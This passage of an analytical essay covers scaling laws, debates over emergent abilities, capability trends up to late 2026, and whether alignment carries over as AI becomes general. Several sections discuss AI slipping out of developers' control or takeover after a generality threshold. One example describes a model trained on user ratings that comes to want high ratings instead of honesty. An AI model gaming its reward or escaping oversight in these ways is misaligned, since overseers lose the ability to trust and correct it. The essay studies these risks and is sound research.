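Scaling laws are formulas that predict how far a model's loss will fall with more weights, text or computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss follows a power law in each of the three. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-millionfold range, and design details such as the network's width or depth had little effect.

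Under a power law, multiplying computing power by the same factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. If ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by 15 percent, the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 15 percent, and a thousandfold increase cuts the original loss by 39 percent in total. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a large model from the losses of a series of small ones. But the loss is an average over every token in a huge collection of text, so nobody can tell from it whether the model will be able to add up an invoice.

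### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected published results on tasks that every small model failed and some larger model could do. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

Many of the reported jumps appeared with few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a test of short sums and multiplications, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. Scores for Google's LaMDA also started near zero and rose sharply at 68 billion. On an exam covering 57 subjects, including history and law, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280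 billion did much better.

In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later succeeded at 540 billion weights without the changes they had proposed.

People who expect a sharp left turn can treat these results as small cases of what they predict, because more of the same training produced something new. But the abilities that Wei's group lists appeared one at a time, at sizes from 40 million weights to 540 billion, whereas a generality threshold would bring many abilities at about the same size. The exact sizes also mean little. GPT-3 had a version with 13 billion weights and the next had 175 billion, so anything that improved steadily between them would look like a jump.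 Training on instructions harmed a Google model with 8 billion weights and helped one with about 100 billion, but other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

### Marking an answer all or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

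| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11 percent |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35 percent |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60 percent |

The largest improvement in the first column, from 0.50 to 0.80, barely raises the score in the last column, while the much smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 more than triples it. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test with 200 questions, a model in the top row has an 82 percent chance of getting every question wrong, in which case researchers would conclude that it can't do the task.

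Schaeffer's group tested whether scoring methods could explain sudden jumps, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring methods showed any emergent abilities, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed cases. The group also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

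Wei's group had anticipated part of this. They checked six of their tasks and found that the loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores still looked random. But they thought strict marking was an incomplete explanation, because they could not use it to predict the size at which a score would start to rise, and because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right.

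A jump caused by the metric effect can still be dangerous, because someone who wants a working program or weapon needs every step to be right. The last column of the table is therefore the one that matters in practice. But a developer who tracks the chance of success at each step can calculate in advance when the whole task will start to work. A model gets half of its ten-token answers right once it reaches 93.3 percent accuracy per token. It needs 99.3 percent for 100-token answers and 99.93 percent for 1,000-token answers.

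### What later studies found

Strict marking explains some jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the 57-subject exam and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, to test snapshots of models taken during training. It scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability the model gave the correct option, and by the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three measures began to improve once the loss fell below a certain point. Schaeffer's group, by contrast, had found that using the Brier score removed the jumps from LaMDA's results on BIG-Bench.

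Training the same small model repeatedly with different random starting weights gives another reason for doubt. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with addition, then tested whether the models could handle numbers of other lengths. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even on a continuous score. If 2 of 20 runs learn the rule at one model size and 8 of 20 at the next, the average success rate rises from 10 to 40 percent, although each model either learned the rule or didn't. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once can't rely on such an average to predict how that model will turn out.

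Other researchers have had some success at forecasting individual tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network on the records of publicly available models. As these models grew, performance improved steadily on some tasks, levelled off on some and got worse on others. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, against 3.6 for the usual formula. That average could still include a few large misses, which would matter most for predicting sudden jumps.

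*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, describes another way to forecast new abilities. Extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than usual. Researchers measured how this shift changed with the amount of extra training, and could then use small models alone to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a model three or four times larger might cross the human threshold, so a method with this reach could be useful if researchers know which ability to test for.

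*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts the conclusion of Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities are combinations of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (a model's use of examples and information in its prompt) rather than new abilities. If they are right, the growth of in-context learning deserves more attention than the list of tasks it makes possible.

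### Jumps inside the network

In-context learning is the best-documented case of a sudden change inside a language model. An attention head is a part of a network that selects which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head predicts "C".

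In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues tracked when these heads formed as models trained. They scored in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th, since a model that uses earlier text well should predict later tokens better. The heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the score changed abruptly in the same window. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

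The researchers found no change in the training schedule that could have caused this, and they saw the same pattern when they trained some small models on different text. They also compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the change. The later model did worse wherever a token was repeated but followed by a different token than before, as one would expect if it had begun to copy. Then they altered the network's design so that the heads could form more easily. Single-layer models developed this kind of in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and in deeper models the change came earlier. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the heads cause in-context learning.

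Even here, it is unclear how sudden the change is at the smallest scale. Barez and colleagues report that in controlled experiments many heads became induction heads gradually, and that the sharp improvement came from their combined effect. The timing was also predictable in a simplified task studied by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

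Grokking, or delayed generalization, looks just as abrupt from the outside. In the standard experiment, a small network learns modular arithmetic, such as clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It soon gets all its training examples right, but its answers to new problems stay near chance for a long time before improving sharply. Researchers who examined the internal workings of such networks found that they add using trigonometric identities. The parts that do this develop gradually during the plateau, while the network still relies on memorized answers. The score on new problems jumps when the general method takes over and training removes those answers.

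Someone who knew what to measure could therefore have seen the change coming. But Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all such early warnings are retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism first and then look for signs of it in earlier snapshots. Grokking also occurs almost only in narrow, closed problems, and nobody has shown that its measured patterns carry over to the training of large language models.

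The total loss can stay smooth even when individual abilities appear suddenly. The survey describes a proposal by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn separate skills, each perhaps abruptly, and that the jumps blur together because text requires some skills far more often than others. If a network learned 10,000 skills one at a time, and each lowered the loss by 0.01 percent of its starting value, the steps would be too small to see on a graph. If it learned 2,000 of them at once, the loss would drop by 20 percent of its starting value, and developers would notice.

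A smooth loss curve is therefore evidence against a broad jump across many common skills, which is roughly what Soares predicts, but not against a jump in a single skill. A sudden gain in a skill that matters for one token in a million would barely change the loss, however dangerous the skill was.

### Where the trends stood in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* tracks the progress of released models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had grown about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Data up to September 2026 showed growth of about 14 points a year, so the faster pace had lasted about two years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that month with a score of 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

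The latest score is above this trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The index rose eight points in about ten weeks, a gain that had been taking seven months. One model is weak evidence, because new models are released at irregular intervals and each score has a margin of error.

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models, and found a similar acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was uncertain. They also warned that the benchmarks favour tasks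 that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

The shape of the acceleration helps distinguish sudden generality from automated research. A threshold would appear as a step, after which progress might return to its old rate, while automated research would make the whole line steeper. Suppose an index stands at 150 and rises 15 points a year. It reaches 170 after eight months whether it jumps by 10 and then continues at the old rate or doubles its rate with no jump. By 16 months the two cases differ, with the index at 180 after the jump and 190 at the doubled rate.

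In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he says someone who looked only at public models could argue for it. If he is right, the evidence favours a steeper trend, which fits automated research better than it fits a threshold.

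METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR put it at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview three years later. That is eight doublings, or one every four to five months. But METR said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

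Such a curve could arise without any jump. Suppose a task takes one step a minute and a single mistake ruins it. A horizon of three and a half minutes implies mistakes on 18 percent of steps, and a horizon of 16 hours implies mistakes on 0.07 percent. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at about the same intervals. Real models notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual figures would differ.

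Time-horizon estimates can also be distorted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that moved quickly through this easier range would seem to have jumped. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, and a jump of one doubling by a single model would be hard to distinguish from error.

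METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

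Figures from everyday work are lower. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* contends that in October the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, measured at 80 percent success, was falling further behind the level expected from METR's chart. Neither set of figures shows anything like a jump.

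On some individual tests, by contrast, AI systems went from near failure to near success within months. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports best scores on its standard set-up of 0.5 percent at release in March 2026, 30.2 percent in July and 62.7 percent in September, the last by GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success were about 1 to 199 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, so they roughly tripled each month in both intervals. Three scores can't establish a trend, but these are consistent with steady growth in the odds.

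On the same September day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Its weights were the same, so better handling of information alone raised the score by 37 points. This is a modest example of how a missing piece can hold back ability a model already has.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. The problem sets differ because Epoch AI cut the original 50 problems to 43 after finding errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath as a whole. The errors alone can't account for the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and a correct answer to each had been marked wrong, the corrected July 2025 score would be at most about 47 percent.

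### What would count against a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve is smooth, but point out on the If Anyone Builds It website that progress looks jumpy from other points of view. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol shocked people, although researchers could afterwards draw a graph of the steady improvement behind it. On graphs, the transformer looks like a modest advance over rival designs, but AI became far more useful with it. Both cases resemble the table of ten-token answers, where small gains at each step suddenly made the whole answer come out right.

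Smooth progress so far is weaker evidence about the next model than it may seem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a threshold for a sudden jump lies within the next ten tenfold increases in training, and that each increase is equally likely to contain it. After three uneventful increases, that person should lower the chance that the threshold exists to about 41 percent. But the chance that the next increase will cross it rises from 5 to about 6 percent, because fewer increases remain that could contain it.

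Uneven progress is more informative. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If abilities keep arriving at different times, that weakens the claim that they will generalize together. Those who expect a threshold can reply that they also expect uneven progress before it, so the pattern would count against them only if it persisted in systems that can do most of a skilled person's work.

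Successful predictions would also count as evidence, provided that researchers published them before training the model. If forecasts from small models kept coming true on each task and at each fourfold increase in computing power, a surprise would become less likely. Simultaneous misses in many unrelated fields would be the clearest available sign of a threshold, though a single miss would mean little.

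The most direct test is to measure how well models learn from their context window, the text they can take into account at one time. Developers could give models of increasing size a long introduction to an invented subject, then measure on a continuous scale how much it improves their answers. If the improvement grew steadily with model size, it would be harder to argue that models suddenly acquire a general ability to learn.

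Even that result would not rule out a sudden jump. The benefit from each lesson could grow smoothly until each lesson led, on average, to more than one further lesson, and learning could then run away like a chain reaction in a nuclear pile. A reassuring curve also might not apply to a system that stores its lessons and builds on them. Developers would have to run the same test on systems with lasting memory and measure whether what the systems learn in one month makes them learn faster in the next.

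## Whether language models are already past the threshold

Some researchers believe that AI has already crossed a generality threshold slowly, which would also have produced smooth progress. If they are right, Soares's prediction has already been tested. Other researchers think today's models still lack something essential, and the two sides often mean different things by "general".

### Those who say generality has arrived

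Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that people will one day see ChatGPT and its contemporaries as the first true AGIs. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. In their view, invented citations and arithmetic mistakes don't disqualify a model, since a system without any such flaws would be a superintelligence.

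They wrote that these models had crossed a threshold that earlier AI had not. But they also accepted Schaeffer's argument that abilities grow continuously, and suspected that the gap between humans and other apes might be an illusion too. The two claims are compatible if the threshold is just a point people chose on a continuous curve, but then crossing it gives no reason to expect a jump.

In February 2026 four academics made the same case in *Nature*. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accepted that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They argued that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge AI in the same way.

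Pope also thinks the sharp left turn has already happened, but his argument is about how models are trained and doesn't require current models to match people at anything. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he writes that developers have "figured out and applied the sharp left turn", because modern training avoids the waste that human culture ended.

### Those who say something is missing

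In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes describes generality as the ability to start out not knowing how to do something and then figure it out. He thinks counting what a system can do is the wrong approach. By his standard, the models of January 2025 fell short because they did not keep what they worked out.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has disputed both claims that AGI has arrived. He answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Three years later, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and become unreliable when conditions change slightly, and that people still have to set the tasks and correct the results.

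François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed a different measure in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a model that has studied a million similar problems earns little credit for solving one more.

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can tell how far away the threshold is, because people don't understand what carried human ancestors across it. By the same argument, nobody should be sure that it still lies ahead. Yet *If Anyone Builds It* takes for granted that recent advances haven't got AIs "all the way", presumably because no AI has yet pulled away from the rest as humans did from other animals.

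### Breadth of knowledge

*Position* (2023), a paper on measuring progress towards AGI, uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered several kinds of breadth, including the topics a model can discuss, the languages it speaks and the forms of input it accepts. Large models could translate between pairs of languages for which their training data contained no example translations.

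Few people now deny that language models have this breadth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's September 2026 model, claims a leading position in subjects from software engineering to science. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can describe in words and measure the results of. That leaves out much of what matters in an AI takeover, such as choosing a strategy whose success won't be clear for years.

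Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that high scores show general ability, even on measurable tasks. They cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. This suggests that the models relied on cues other than the patient's condition. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, raised a more fundamental objection that a large enough table could list a good reply to everything anyone might type and still have no intelligence.

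Maudlin's table shows that good behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, but this matters less for predictions of takeover, because a system that could explain how to defeat every defence would be dangerous whatever went on inside it. The table is useful in practice as a warning about tests, since a real model may answer well because the questions resemble those in its training, and then fail on a new kind of question.

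If the threshold is breadth of competence, AI passed it over several generations of models. That would support Soares's expectation that training on many things produces competence in fields nobody trained for, though much of language models' breadth came from training text that covered those fields directly. This history would also count against his expectation that the rise would be sudden and that control would fail at the same time.

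### Learning new tasks quickly

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the most important kind of breadth was learning from a prompt. For example, they told a model that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, and asked for some. "Fast" and "slow" would be a correct answer. The word was new, so the model had to apply a rule it had just read.

Chen and colleagues dismissed the complaint that models need far more examples than children do, replying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a reasonable way to judge current skill, but the speed of learning is central to a sharp left turn. Suppose two systems are equally good at chemistry, and one can learn a new branch of it in an afternoon from a few papers, while the other needs its developers to retrain it for three months. The developers decide what the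 second system learns next, but the first may learn things without their knowledge.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing this, because the system has to work out each game's rules and goals without instructions (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-6 Astra's results make it hard to argue that language models can't cope with new settings, at least when the setting is a small game with a definite way to win.

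Astra got its near-perfect score using software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that memory could be what language models lack. But this memory lasted only for the game, and nothing Astra learned in one game changed the weights it used in later ones.

### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI says they solve hundreds of open problems, fully or in part.

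The table combines figures from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). Actu Alt Plus, a small French outlet, is the only source for the number of manuscripts verified in Lean.

| OpenAI's release, as of 8 October 2026 | Number |
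|---|---|
| Problems put to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of related results | 372 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Manuscripts verified in Lean | 162 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised | 14 |

The model apparently produced something worth publishing on roughly one problem in ten, although a family may cover more than one problem. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

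A company representative said that about half the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. By Actu Alt Plus's count, 78 percent of the manuscripts had no Lean verification. Both figures could be right, because one verified proof may settle a result that several manuscripts discuss. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain, because OpenAI itself found the error within a day, when outside mathematicians had hardly begun to read the manuscripts.

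Reading the manuscripts may take a long time. 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarizes an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague found the manuscript on a problem he knew well so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. The article also reports a dispute over OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which the company denies.

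Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing Terence Tao, they argued that the proofs mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Many people have worked on the Unique Games Conjecture, so if that proof survives review, their objection will no longer apply to all of mathematics.

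Even so, a verified proof would meet only part of Byrnes's standard. People chose the 4,000 problems, and Lean could check the answers. Lean confirms only that a proof follows from its assumptions, so someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original question and whether the result matters.

Byrnes also asks whether an AI can build on what it finds. Among the withdrawn results, a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so some of the results did build on others, though only to a small extent. But most of the results came from one fixed procedure of about three hours, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that the model got better at mathematics by solving the earlier problems.

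### Two research questions and a week to answer them

Subjects without an automatic checker are a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of Claude Opus 4.8, web access and computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

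They chose this design because ordinary reviews are a weak test. One company's system has had a paper accepted at a major language-research conference, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee.

The agents did all the engineering except for one software fault, which the researchers fixed. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who had made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck at this stage. However, the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, and both scores meant rejection. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside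 the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they kept their basic approach.

Pope argues that an AI can teach itself a subject if it is better at telling good work from bad than at producing good work, because it can then train on its best attempts. Kirgis and colleagues think they may have found such a gap. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Giving the same reviewer some strong papers that the public hasn't seen would test whether it can tell good work from bad.

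Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one question failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and Astra came out after their experiments.

AI does better on long projects when success is easier to recognize. The same research programme, CRUX, introduced in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, had earlier asked an agent to build a breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. According to daily.dev, the agent did this almost without help, for about $1,000 and with two errors. Developers have written thousands of such apps, and Apple's decision to accept or reject a new one shows whether the agent succeeded. The agents working on the research questions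 had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they gave up on their best ideas within hours.

### What each answer does to Soares's argument

If generality means breadth, or the ability to learn a new game within a few hours, language models had passed the threshold by mid-2026. Their developers still decide what to train and release, despite some serious failures of control, so on either definition Soares's claim that control fails "in the same stroke" looks much weaker. Yudkowsky's version holds up better because it allows a long delay between when a system becomes general and when it breaks with its makers' aims.

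If generality means open-ended discovery, the evidence indicates that language models have not yet crossed the threshold, and their good behaviour so far is weak evidence either way about how they would behave after crossing it. But the abilities they already have would make a later jump bigger. An AI that gained the ability to retain what it learns in 2020 would have had only crude skills to build on. An AI that gained it now would already be able to write software and solve research problems in mathematics, and would know most of the written record. People who call today's models general and people who fear an overhang can therefore cite the same results.

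Someone who doesn't know which definition is right can still work out how much it matters. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Soares is right that control fails at the threshold. Suppose also that models past the threshold would have a 10 percent chance of staying under control this long if he is right and a 90 percent chance if he is wrong, while models short of it would stay under control either way. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that models are past the threshold, their record so far should lower her estimate that Soares is right to 43 percent. If she thinks that chance is 80 percent, her estimate should fall to 23 percent. Deciding where the threshold lies would therefore affect her estimate more than another year of good behaviour would.

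### A threshold that moves

Both sides can defend their position by redefining the threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig advised critics in 2023 to wait a few weeks before declaring a weakness permanent, since new models kept removing such weaknesses. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the other side of weakening the definition of AGI until it meant high test scores or economically useful work. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks Chen and colleagues also changed their standard partway through their argument. He says they defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then called it human-centred bias to require tasks that need a body.

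By Soares's phrase "general enough to be dangerous", every model that hasn't endangered the world falls short of the threshold, so the threshold moves as models improve without anyone redefining it. To be testable, the threshold has to be one that researchers can detect before anyone is in danger.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues would work as a test if people agreed before the next attempt on what the results would mean. They could predict now what will happen when an agent answers ten unpublished research questions well enough for the original authors to accept most of the papers. Those who expect a sharp left turn could say how soon afterwards they would expect broad gains in untrained fields, and Pope or Christiano could describe the steady progress they would expect instead. Byrnes would probably want the agent to keep what it learned from the first question and do better on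 the tenth.

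## Whether alignment carries over when capabilities grow

Soares expects alignment to fail at this threshold, wherever it lies, partly by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, but people still invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

### Fifty children or two

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims that he thinks his critics confuse. The first, which he hopes nobody disputes, is that people don't pursue fitness for its own sake and regularly give some of it up for other things they value. The second is that an AI whose objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness would not produce a particularly good future. A couple who stop at two children because they also want careers and holidays still value children. An AI with a similar regard for human welfare might provide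 a little of it and use nearly all its remaining resources for its other aims.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that only humans' success at copying their genes matters, and that their motives are a detail. If a typical great ape species scores 1 on this measure, he puts the human score above 10,000. The equivalent of an AI catastrophe would be a score of zero, where intelligence had led people to stop reproducing and die out. He adds that if such extinctions were common, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species, and he knows of none.

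Cannell is right that a species can thrive even if its members don't care about fitness. The absence of ruins from extinct species is weaker evidence, because humans are the only species known to have become capable of leaving ruins. Even if half of all such species died out, a single one would have a 50% chance of surviving.

Several readers objected that Cannell had picked the wrong score. Natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 5 percent more offspring than everyone else, but each copy of the gene slightly reduces how many offspring everybody has, perhaps by fouling the water. The gene goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 190 generations, even if the population shrinks throughout. Judged by share, a rich couple who could raise ten children and choose two are failing.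 Cannell replied that his argument holds as long as the score isn't zero. But one reader pointed out that defining a search process's goal as whatever it produced makes misalignment impossible by definition.

Another reader expected natural selection to correct the error, since people who want many children will leave more descendants. That could take a long time, as twenty generations last about five centuries and the contraceptive pill is less than seventy years old. Soares similarly thinks gradient descent would be too slow to correct an AI that learns as it runs.

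Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, defines natural selection more broadly, as a process that favours whatever comes into existence and lasts. She thinks people are doing astonishingly well by that standard and may one day spread to other galaxies, even though the urges that got them this far took shape some 200,000 years ago. She grants a large chance that they will wreck everything first. One reader answered that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so people would want them whatever natural selection had favoured. The reader would be much more optimistic if developers only needed an AI to want what nearly every AI will want anyway. An AI that took over the world and lasted for a billion years would do very well by Grace's standard.

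Kaj Sotala rejects the premise that natural selection optimized people for fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he argues that at any given time natural selection favours particular traits, such as an appetite for sweet food, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. People still have that appetite, so he thinks evolution suggests that alignment generalizes robustly. This offers developers limited reassurance, because on his account a learner ends up wanting what the process rewarded, which may differ from what the designers wanted. A company that rewards high user ratings in the hope of getting honesty might get a model that wants high ratings.

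Pope thinks the comparison fails because no one trained people in the ancestral world and then released them into the modern one. A child born today learns from the start in a world with ice cream and contraceptives. Today's people are therefore a new training run of much the same design on different data, and Pope says we can't learn from them what happens when a model that has finished training meets unfamiliar inputs. He is mostly right, but some people did meet modern inventions only as adults, such as the women who grew up before the pill went on sale in 1960 and later took it. Pope's point is also weaker for an AI that never stops learning, which was the kind Byrnes had in mind when he replaced evolution with his fictional designer, Ev.

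In 2023, Pope turned from evolution to AI development, listing eight alignment techniques, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to spread training over many chips. He expected no serious conflict in any of the 88 possible pairs. He also expected a safety technique developed for models trained by an older recipe to carry over to models trained by a newer one. This is good evidence about steady engineering progress, but it is little evidence about an AI that gains its abilities by some other route, and most of Soares's case concerns such an AI.

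### Judging a result and achieving it

Developers who train a model on human ratings usually also train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. In 2024 Beren Millidge came across a remark in a technical paper that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers. He argued in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that this undermines the case for doom.

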